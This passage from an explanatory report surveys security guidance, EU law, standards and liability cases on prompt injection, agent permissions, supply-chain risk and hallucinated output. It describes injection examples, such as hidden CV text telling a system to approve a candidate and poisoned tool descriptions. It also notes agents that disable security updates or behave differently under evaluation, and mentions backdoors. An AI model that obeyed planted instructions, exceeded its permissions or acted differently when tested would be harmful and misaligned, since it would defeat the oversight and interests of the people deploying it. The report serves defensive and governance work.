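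A count of incidents also doesn't measure the risk of each use, because it leaves out the uses that cause no harm. In a hypothetical example, a company's assistant answers a million questions in a year, and 50 of the answers cause harm. It also reads 1,000 hostile emails, and two of them succeed. Harmful errors outnumber successful injections by 25 to one, but the chance of harm is 40 times higher for each hostile email (0.2%) than for each question (0.005%). If an error costs £20 on average and a successful injection costs £4,200, the errors cost £1,000 in total and the injections £8,400.

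Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because a rising count may mean more attacks, more users or more thorough record-keeping. This problem predates LLMs. OSVDB's *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015) criticised a news report claiming that SQL injection vulnerabilities had surged to their highest level in three years. The report's figures came from CVE, which did not promise to cover every public disclosure.

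Lambros recommends spending money first where votes and incidents agree, because he regards them as independent evidence. Their independence is doubtful, since practitioners read about the same incidents that end up in the databases. He argues more convincingly that a company's data on its own exposure is more useful than any published ranking, and that limiting what a model can reach is worthwhile whether injection ranks first or twelfth. The purchasing assistant's owner can work out how many emails from outsiders it reads and how much money its login could move, and neither number depends on how anyone classified other companies' incidents.

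## Security guidance and law for injection, permissions and components

The purchasing assistant's owner may find that any stranger can email it and that its login could be used to empty the bank account. Few laws written for AI systems yet require anyone to fix this, although general duties, such as protecting personal data, still apply. Public bodies mostly give advice, which a company can ignore without breaking the law. The main binding rules are the European Union's, and they apply mostly to companies that sell software or high-risk AI systems.

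### The six-agency guidance

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The guidance has no legal force. Its five categories do not correspond one-to-one to prompt injection, hallucination, excessive permissions and supply-chain exposure.

| Category | Typical problem | Where the four risks appear |
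|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals its identity | Excessive permissions |
| Design and configuration | A system checks permissions only at start-up | Excessive permissions, unvetted components |
| Behaviour | An agent misreads its goal or obeys an attacker | Prompt injection |
| Structure | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | Malicious components, spreading hallucinations |
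| Accountability | Nobody can trace or explain an error | Hallucination |

Only excessive permissions have a category largely to themselves. The behaviour category can also include the recklessness that Anthropic found in its models. The agencies give the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

One of their hypothetical cases involves most of these risks at once. Several agents share a job, and a small flaw makes them keep replanning until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then hallucinate, and others accept the false output as true. In this state, an agent picks a malicious outside tool, which sends harmful instructions into the system and takes over a second agent. The other agents trust the compromised agent, so the attacker reaches confidential documents.

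The agencies' firmest advice is to never grant agents "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the purchasing assistant, because paying suppliers is risky and sensitive. But the same document sets out controls for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk tasks. It also recommends phased deployment, so the agencies probably mean that a company should start with low-risk tasks and add access gradually.

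Their advice on permissions is specific enough to test. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, listed in a registry, and other systems should refuse any agent or key not in it. An agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call. An auditor could compare the registry with the agents actually running, check that systems refuse an unregistered key, and confirm that no agent can write to the logs that record its actions.

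For components, the agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions, and an inventory of the software in each product. They also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An auditor could ask an agent to use an unapproved tool and check whether the request fails.

The agencies advise developers to counter injection by ranking instructions by source, validating inputs and adding filters that look for malicious instructions. They claim only that input controls "can partially mitigate" many common risks. An auditor can confirm that a filter exists and read the results of test attacks, but the agencies set no attack success rate above which an application fails.

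They also want companies to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity work, because AI systems are IT systems that run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. In practice, the team that manages employees' accounts would also manage the purchasing assistant's accounts, and the team that tracks vulnerable packages would also track the assistant's connectors.

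This works well for permissions and components, which security teams have dealt with for decades. It is less convincing for hallucination, which intrusion-detection tools usually miss. The agencies acknowledge part of the difficulty, noting that security tools for agents have gaps and that controls designed for people do not always suit agents.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as biometric identification or screening job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are, or are safety components of, certain regulated products that need an outside assessment, such as medical devices. Article 15 would normally cover a recruiter's system for scoring CVs, but probably not the purchasing assistant, because Annex III does not list paying invoices.

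*Article 15*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. These would apply to the CV-scoring system as follows.

- **Accuracy.** The provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. A qualification that the model invents for a candidate counts against accuracy.
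- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example when half of a CV fails to load. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this.
- **Cybersecurity.** The system must resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Hidden text telling the system to approve a candidate is an attempt to do this.

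The article does not use the terms "prompt injection" or "hallucination". Its list of attacks specific to AI includes inputs designed to make a model err, and a planted instruction is arguably one. The general duty to resist manipulation would cover planted instructions in any case. It is less certain that the article covers direct injection, because the person typing may be an authorised user rather than a third party.

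The same list includes poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, which are some of the ways a model can acquire a backdoor. Article 15 has no rule on how much access a system should have, but a provider could limit permissions to help meet the duties on robustness and cybersecurity.

It is still unclear how much accuracy or resistance is enough. The article requires an "appropriate" level, and the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

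An auditor can check the paperwork more easily. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has recorded tests under difficult conditions. A provider could answer yes to both and still have a system that one hostile CV in fifty fools. The auditor would then have to judge whether a 2% failure rate against hostile CVs is appropriate for hiring.

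These rules do not apply yet. They were due to cover high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. They did not change the wording of Article 15.

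Older systems get more time. If a provider lawfully puts a CV-scoring system on the market in November 2027, Article 15 will not apply to it until its design changes significantly. Replacing its language model might well count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The Digital Omnibus also revised the Act's rule on suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. An auditor could ask for the agreements. Free, open-source components such as litellm are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not, even under an open licence.

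### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products because it applies to software and connected devices with or without AI. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers that sell in the EU. The purchasing assistant's owner sells no software, so the Act would affect it through its suppliers, such as the vendor of the accounting connector.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The vendor will then have to exercise due diligence when it builds third-party components, including free ones, into its product. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. It must also keep a machine-readable bill of materials.

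That inventory must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the components a product uses directly. This minimum could leave out an indirect dependency such as FutureSearch's copy of litellm, so an auditor should check whether the inventory exists and how many levels of dependencies it covers.

The Act also requires a product to have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and a limited attack surface, and to record relevant internal activity, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes these requirements applicable. An auditor could install the connector with its default settings and check what it can do. But if the customer gives it the finance director's bank login, the excessive permission is the customer's decision, not a defect in the connector.

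Another rule requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It fits LLM applications badly because prompt injection is a known weakness that patches may never remove, as David C of the NCSC argues. If regulators counted every susceptibility to injection as such a vulnerability, vendors could hardly sell LLM applications. But the rule is tied to the risk assessment, which leaves room for a milder reading in which vendors must fix particular flaws, such as the gaps in Copilot's link filter, and limit the effects of the rest.

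### Reporting duties already in force

The Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They send the reports to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through the online tool that ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes.

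Suppose the connector's vendor learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product to change account numbers.

1. By nine on Tuesday, the vendor must send an early warning.
2. By nine on Thursday, it must describe the product, the flaw, the attack and any measures that users can take.
3. Once a fix or workaround is available, it has 14 days to send a final report.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the first two deadlines are the same for a severe incident, and that the final report is due within a month. The vendor must also inform affected customers. An auditor could use internal messages to find when staff first knew of the problem and compare that with the time of the early warning.

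The reporting duty covers products already on the market. It continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Manufacturers do not have to search old products for flaws, because the duty begins only when they become aware of one. Small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

An incident is severe if, among other things, it has led or could lead to malicious code running in a user's systems. If the litellm compromise had happened after September, a manufacturer that had shipped a product containing a malicious version would very probably have had to report it. EchoLeak would probably not have required a report, because it had no known victims.

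A successful prompt injection can also count as a severe incident, whether or not anyone calls it a vulnerability. Incidents are severe if they harm a product's ability to protect sensitive data, as when an assistant sends confidential files to a stranger. However, the manufacturer only has to report an incident once it knows about it. A customer who discovers such a theft has no duty under this Act to report it, although anyone may do so voluntarily, and the Act provides that reporting does not in itself increase liability.

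These reports could eventually improve the limited public record of injections. ENISA must analyse them for trends every two years, with the first analysis due by September 2028. That analysis may include more successful injections than existing databases do, but only if manufacturers notice the injections and describe the cause.

A high-risk AI system that is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets that law's security requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary level of protection. This rule does not cover Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness. A CV-scoring vendor could use it for defences against hidden instructions, but would still have to deal separately with invented qualifications.

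### NIST's work on identity and controls

In the United States, NIST has concentrated on establishing which agent is acting and what it may do. NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. In a notice, NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, how to prove later which agent took an action, and on controls against prompt injection.

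The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST has since started a series of articles on the subject. Fisher (2026) argues for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) discusses the systems that manage those identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

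In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing identity and access tokens to attackers. An auditor could look for long-lived tokens in places that agents and their tools can read, such as the environment variables from which the litellm malware stole secrets.

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. An overlay selects and adjusts controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for LLM assistants, single agents and groups of agents. NIST removed "AI" from the project's name in October 2026 to comply with an executive order on terminology.

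As of 20 October, the project had published an outline for predictive AI but listed no draft for agents. Auditors therefore have no agent overlay, but the existing catalogue includes least privilege. To apply it, an auditor could list the rights of each account the purchasing assistant uses and ask the owner to justify every one.

### ETSI's baseline requirements

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also refer readers to EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI. It sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems from design to disposal. Its 13 principles include securing the supply chain, documenting data, models and prompts, and monitoring system behaviour.

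An auditor could ask to see the records these principles call for. They might check whether the purchasing assistant's owner knows which model version is running, who last changed the developer's instructions, and whether anyone reviews the logs. Good records would make an injection easier to investigate, but they would not show how often injections succeed.

Following the standard is voluntary. Under the AI Act, a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only if the EU has published a reference to it for that purpose in its Official Journal.

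### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard covers the moment before an agent acts. A group whose contributors include Rock Lambros and Zenity's Michael Bargury launched it on 27 May 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance*. OWASP announced in September that the group had donated the standard to OWASP's generative AI project. The standard is open source and no single company controls it, according to the launch announcement on 01net, *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*.

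OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks, which are points where an agent's software hands control to a separate policy check. In the purchasing assistant, a hook could sit just before the payment tool. When the model requests a payment, the software would pause and send the details to the policy check, which might refuse payment to any account not on the approved list. The owner could keep the same policy after moving to another agent framework, because the policy does not depend on one framework's code.

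Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS. According to Microsoft, agent security rules tend to be scattered across hidden prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines, with no common way to apply them. Both specifications try to solve this problem, so an auditor who hears that a product "supports ACS" should ask which one the vendor means.

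The auditor could then request a payment to an unapproved account and check that the software blocks it and records the attempt. This test matters because support may be incomplete. A roadmap in a copy of the ACS code repository puts the ability to deny or modify operations over MCP in the last stage listed. Hooks also act only on what passes through them, so a hook before each tool call would not have stopped the litellm malware, which ran without making any tool calls.

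### A pattern with exceptions

Public bodies and standards groups ask for noticeably different things depending on the risk.

| Risk | Main request | Binding EU rules | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Reduce it and monitor for it | Resistance to manipulation, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | How the application did in tests, but not whether that is good enough |
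| Excessive permissions | Separate identities, short-lived credentials, a check on every request | General access control in products from December 2027 | Whether a forbidden action fails |
| Supply-chain exposure | Inventories, approved versions, prompt reporting | Incident reports since September 2026, bills of materials from December 2027 | Whether the records are complete and the reports on time |

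The most precise advice on permissions is not legally binding. The six agencies recommend fresh proof of identity before every privileged call, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act requires only "appropriate control mechanisms", so a company could comply with the law and still fall well short of the advice.

Article 15 will legally require some systems to resist injection, and a serious theft by injection may already be reportable. Components need more than documentation, because an ordinary inventory doesn't show a model's backdoor or the wording of a tool description. The duty in Article 15 to address poisoning is more relevant to backdoors, and the agencies' advice on persuasive language is more relevant to tool descriptions.

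Hallucination is covered by a separate documentation duty, under which providers of high-risk systems will have to declare their systems' accuracy. But declaring an error rate does not determine who pays when an expected error costs a customer money.

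## Who answers for hallucinated output

If the purchasing assistant invents an account number and sends £4,200 to a stranger, cybersecurity law offers little guidance on who bears the loss. Courts and regulators usually assign responsibility for false output after the harm, under rules on careless statements, reputation, professional conduct, personal data and defective products. Most of these rules are older than LLMs, and they differ on who must pay and on whether warning users that an AI system can be wrong reduces liability.

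### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

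In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The link to the correct policy did not help Air Canada, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

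The airline had deployed the chatbot and had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars for its error, including 650.88 in damages. The case did not involve any supplier of the chatbot's software.

This case offers only limited support for a general rule. The British Columbia tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It decided the case on documents alone. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The two fares add up to $10 more than the total the tribunal used, so Moffatt seems to have received slightly too little. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the case does not settle whether a clear disclaimer would have worked.

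The chatbot may not have been an LLM. Air Canada gave no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But the reasoning applies easily to LLMs, because the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's answers were accurate, not how the software produced them.

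### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts hold whoever files a document responsible for its citations. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in a passenger's injury claim and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they stood by the cases and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the judge fined them for bad faith as well as the original error.

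OpenAI paid nothing. A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't help a lawyer in this position, since it gives them another reason to check.

People without lawyers can also lose money. In a 2023 Maine case, the court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees. In Western Australia the same year, another self-represented litigant cited fictitious authorities and lost his appeal, but received no penalty.

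Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains a database of such decisions. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by that date. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, although some decisions may reach the database late. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts.

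The database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses invented citations that nobody checked. Other counts use broader definitions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases. *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a barrister in a $21 million oil dispute based an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

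In another 2026 decision, the High Court in London criticised a senior crown prosecutor who had cited a precedent that did not exist. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". According to the Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, she could have picked up the hallucination without opening a chatbot. Her duty to the court was the same as if she had found the reference in a textbook, because looking up the case would have exposed the mistake either way.

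Software that checks only whether a cited case exists would not catch a brief that describes the case inaccurately. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in a brief. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking its citations, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

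### Defamation

People whom a model describes falsely usually haven't relied on its answer, so a claim like Moffatt's would fail. They can sue for defamation instead, and the defendant is usually the company that made the model.

OpenAI won an early US defamation case over hallucinated output in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had defrauded the group and embezzled its money. A Georgia judge found no negligence or actual malice by OpenAI, according to the ABA Journal. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

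The journalist had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, so the judge concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. The journalist also admitted that he knew the answer was false, according to Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The result might have been different if a reader had believed the accusation and cancelled a contract with Walters.

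A second American case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), has gone further. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss a claim by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over false statements that he attributes to Google's AI. Starbuck still has to prove his claim. techyes' *Anti diversity activist robby starbuck is suing google now* reports that he is seeking $15 million and had already settled a dispute with Meta on undisclosed terms. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

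German courts have been less receptive to warnings. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which the search box had suggested. Google's AI Overview answered "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it listed did not mention the publisher.

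In May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop repeating most of the contested statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

1. A search engine that only lists links has limited responsibility for what other people wrote.
2. The overview was different because it organised and evaluated the material in its own words, and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
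3. Google chose to offer the AI and controls its algorithms, so these were Google's own statements.
4. Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting the authors.
5. If Google were not responsible, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because the authors of the linked pages never made the claims.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that users' ability to disprove a statement does not usually excuse whoever made it. It added that the overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

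The two countries' rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Georgia judge was deciding a claim for damages and considered a particular reader, who did not believe the output. The Munich court was deciding on an injunction, which requires no fault under German law, and considered how an ordinary reader would understand the text. A warning could therefore protect a company from damages in the United States but not from an injunction in Germany.

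The Munich court did not need to decide whether Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained. The same was true in Aachen, where a court issued a similar order in September after Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, notes that the doctor had notified Google twice and that Google had declined to act. If later courts require a complaint first, companies will have to correct errors once they know about them but will not be liable for them before then.

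Google has contested the Munich ruling, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Both German orders came in urgent proceedings, and neither awarded damages.

### The duty of accuracy in data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. Unlike defamation law, it also covers harmless falsehoods. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but could not correct just the date.

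noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in 2025, concerned a much more serious error. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons, and mixed this invention with true details such as his home town. noyb argued that a general disclaimer does not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

These complaints target the model's maker, but a company that uses a model to create records about people has the same duty for those records. A regulator can order a correction or impose a fine, while a person who wants compensation normally has to go to court. The GDPR gives companies no such rights over false statements about them, so the Munich publisher had to rely on German civil law.

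### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must implement it in national law by the same date. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the previous rules.

The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a provider's servers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the product is defective if the victim shows that this is likely.

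The manufacturer is liable, and for an AI system that is usually the developer. A company that only uses the system is not normally liable, but one that sells it under its own name or substantially modifies it can be. Warnings offer little protection because, under the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers also cannot exclude this liability by contract.

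The directive can apply to attacks as well as accidents. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, and a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a hacker exploited the defect. The same rules could therefore apply whether a household robot injured someone because of a prompt injection or a hallucination.

It is less clear whether a false answer is itself a defect. Under the recitals, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021, under the old directive, that printing bad medical advice did not make a newspaper defective. The advice was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's maker could argue that a false answer is also just information. But a victim could plausibly argue that the software itself is unsafe because it produces the answer, whereas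 a newspaper only carries a columnist's advice.

The directive also allows only individuals, not companies, to claim, and only for death, injury, property damage or data loss, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Neither the misdirected £4,200 nor harm to someone's reputation would qualify on its own.

### Professional duties and insurance

Professional rules require lawyers to take reasonable care against both cyber attacks and AI errors. In Formal Opinion 483 (2018), the American Bar Association advised that a data breach is not in itself an ethical violation if the lawyer made reasonable efforts to prevent and detect it. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), it advised lawyers to verify generative AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A careful firm can still suffer a break-in, but an invented citation is strong evidence that nobody checked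 it, because looking it up would have revealed the problem.

Insurance also treats hallucinations and attacks differently. A typical cyber policy covers losses from a security failure, such as unauthorised access to a network. If the purchasing assistant invents an account number, there is no intruder, so the policy probably won't pay. If a forged email causes the same payment, a policy that covers fraud might pay.

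General liability insurance is becoming less certain to cover AI errors. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that adopts the broadest exclusion does not cover injury, property damage or defamation arising from generative AI. A company that makes or deploys a chatbot may then have to pay for the chatbot's errors itself.

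Some insurers sell separate cover. In 2025 Armilla, an AI insurance company, launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays if a model's performance falls below the level expected when the cover began. It would not necessarily pay for a single wrong answer, because the insurer expects some errors from the start.

### When nobody relied on the answer

These rules developed mostly to deal with false statements that a person reads, so they fit less well when an agent acts on a hallucination before anyone sees the output.

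| Rule | Must someone have believed the output? | Would it cover the misdirected £4,200? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Yes, the claimant | No, because the assistant told Harlow Paper nothing |
| Defamation | Not always, but someone must receive the statement | No, because the payment says nothing damaging about anyone |
| Court sanctions | No | No, because they concern court filings |
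| Data protection | No | No, because the record is about a company |
| Product Liability Directive | No | No, because a company lost only money |

The company still owes Harlow the £4,200, since paying a stranger does not settle the debt. It can try to recover the money from the stranger, or from the assistant's vendor if their contract allows it. Otherwise, the company that deployed the agent bears the loss.

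An agent may also harm an outsider. Schneier and Sanders, who welcomed the Munich ruling in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. In a passage that Willison quotes, they say that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by human writers, and that excusing it when an AI writes them would reward companies for replacing people. The same principle could cover an AI agent's actions as well as its statements. The tribunal in *Moffatt* reached a similar result by treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website, without calling it an agent.

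The comparison with a human agent is less helpful when the software does something its owner never authorised. Suppose the purchasing assistant hallucinates a paper shortage and orders 50 boxes from Harlow. Harlow never saw the false stock figure and relied on an order that looked genuine, so the company would probably have to pay. If the assistant ordered 500,000 boxes, the company could argue that Harlow must have realised something was wrong.

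## Why the governance responses differ

Security agencies tell a company to cut the purchasing assistant's banking permissions and list the assistant's components. They ask the company to reduce prompt injection, not eliminate it, and they leave most disputes over a hallucinated account number to contracts and courts. Four claims together could explain these differences.

1. Lawmakers can require people to remove a hazard only if removal is possible. Otherwise they can require people to reduce it, or decide who pays for the harm.
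2. A duty works only if it falls on someone who controls the hazard. Model developers shape a model's behaviour, while deployers (the organisations that put it to use) grant access and choose components.
3. An inspector can check an access list or a component inventory directly, but can only sample a model's behaviour.
4. An attacker makes a failure a matter for security agencies and the police. Without one, it is a matter of product quality and liability.

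The argument explains the rules in hindsight. Lawmakers also considered other factors, such as the powers that agencies already had.

### Removing a hazard or reducing it

David C's case that prompt injection may never go away rests on how LLMs process text. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a related result. A model converts trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal numbers. Suppose an observer sees only those numbers and has to work out which kind of text produced them. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

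½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two distributions of numbers are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Any overlap therefore leaves some error. Untrusted text also feeds into the calculation that produces tool requests, and training covers only some of the endless ways to encode a message. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that a disguised message won't change its actions. Their result does not apply to a policy check outside the model, such as the bank's list of approved accounts.

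The proof rules out a guarantee but allows a very low error rate. If TV were 0.9998, the observer would be wrong once in 10,000 times. The researchers also assume, rather than prove, that the two kinds of text overlap in the model's deeper layers. A law could therefore reasonably require a low rate of successful attacks, but not immunity.

Hallucination is similar, because a model that declined every question would never be wrong but would be useless. With permissions and components, the owner can remove only the excess, because the purchasing assistant still needs permission to make payments and a model to run on.

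### Who controls the hazard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides the work of securing agents among developers, deployers and users in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The brief asks developers to anticipate how others will use their models, assess the general risks and keep improving defences against injection. Deployers can isolate agents, limit their access, monitor them and keep logs. Users decide what to trust an agent with, and the potential damage grows with the permissions they grant. The brief also mentions companies that make tools but gives them no specific duty, which leaves a gap for anyone who relies on a connector like the purchasing assistant's.

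According to the Frontier Model Forum, models fail in ways that are hard to predict, but conventional access controls can determine how far the damage spreads. This argument supports making deployers responsible for controlling access. It also suits the Forum's founders, because it leaves the most dependable controls largely to their customers.

In practice, developers' and deployers' control overlaps. Deployers influence behaviour when they choose a model, because some models resist poisoned tool descriptions far better than others. Developers also influence access, since some offer a "logged out" mode in which an agent works without the user's credentials.

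### What an inspector can check

An auditor can test the bank's payment rule by reading it and then trying to pay a stranger. A model is harder to test because it has so many possible inputs. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate in *SoK* that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens.

Testers have to choose a sample of attacks, and their choices may not match an attacker's. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets and classified thousands of them by technique. Widely used agent benchmarks covered only some techniques, and participants in a public attack competition favoured techniques that those benchmarks underrepresent. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark and badly against real attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that minor changes in wording can alter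 evaluation results, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

Regulators could instead judge individual decisions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. An experienced clerk could then give evidence on whether a careful colleague would have paid Harlow Paper's supposed new account. The comparison is less useful when an attack relies on a string of characters that would mean nothing to a clerk.

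Components fall between permissions and behaviour, because even a complete inventory can include a backdoored model.

### What an attacker changes

The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Prompt Injection Hacking* presents injection as a form of hacking that can expose trade secrets. Because injection involves an attacker, the police have someone to look for and designers face an opponent who adapts.

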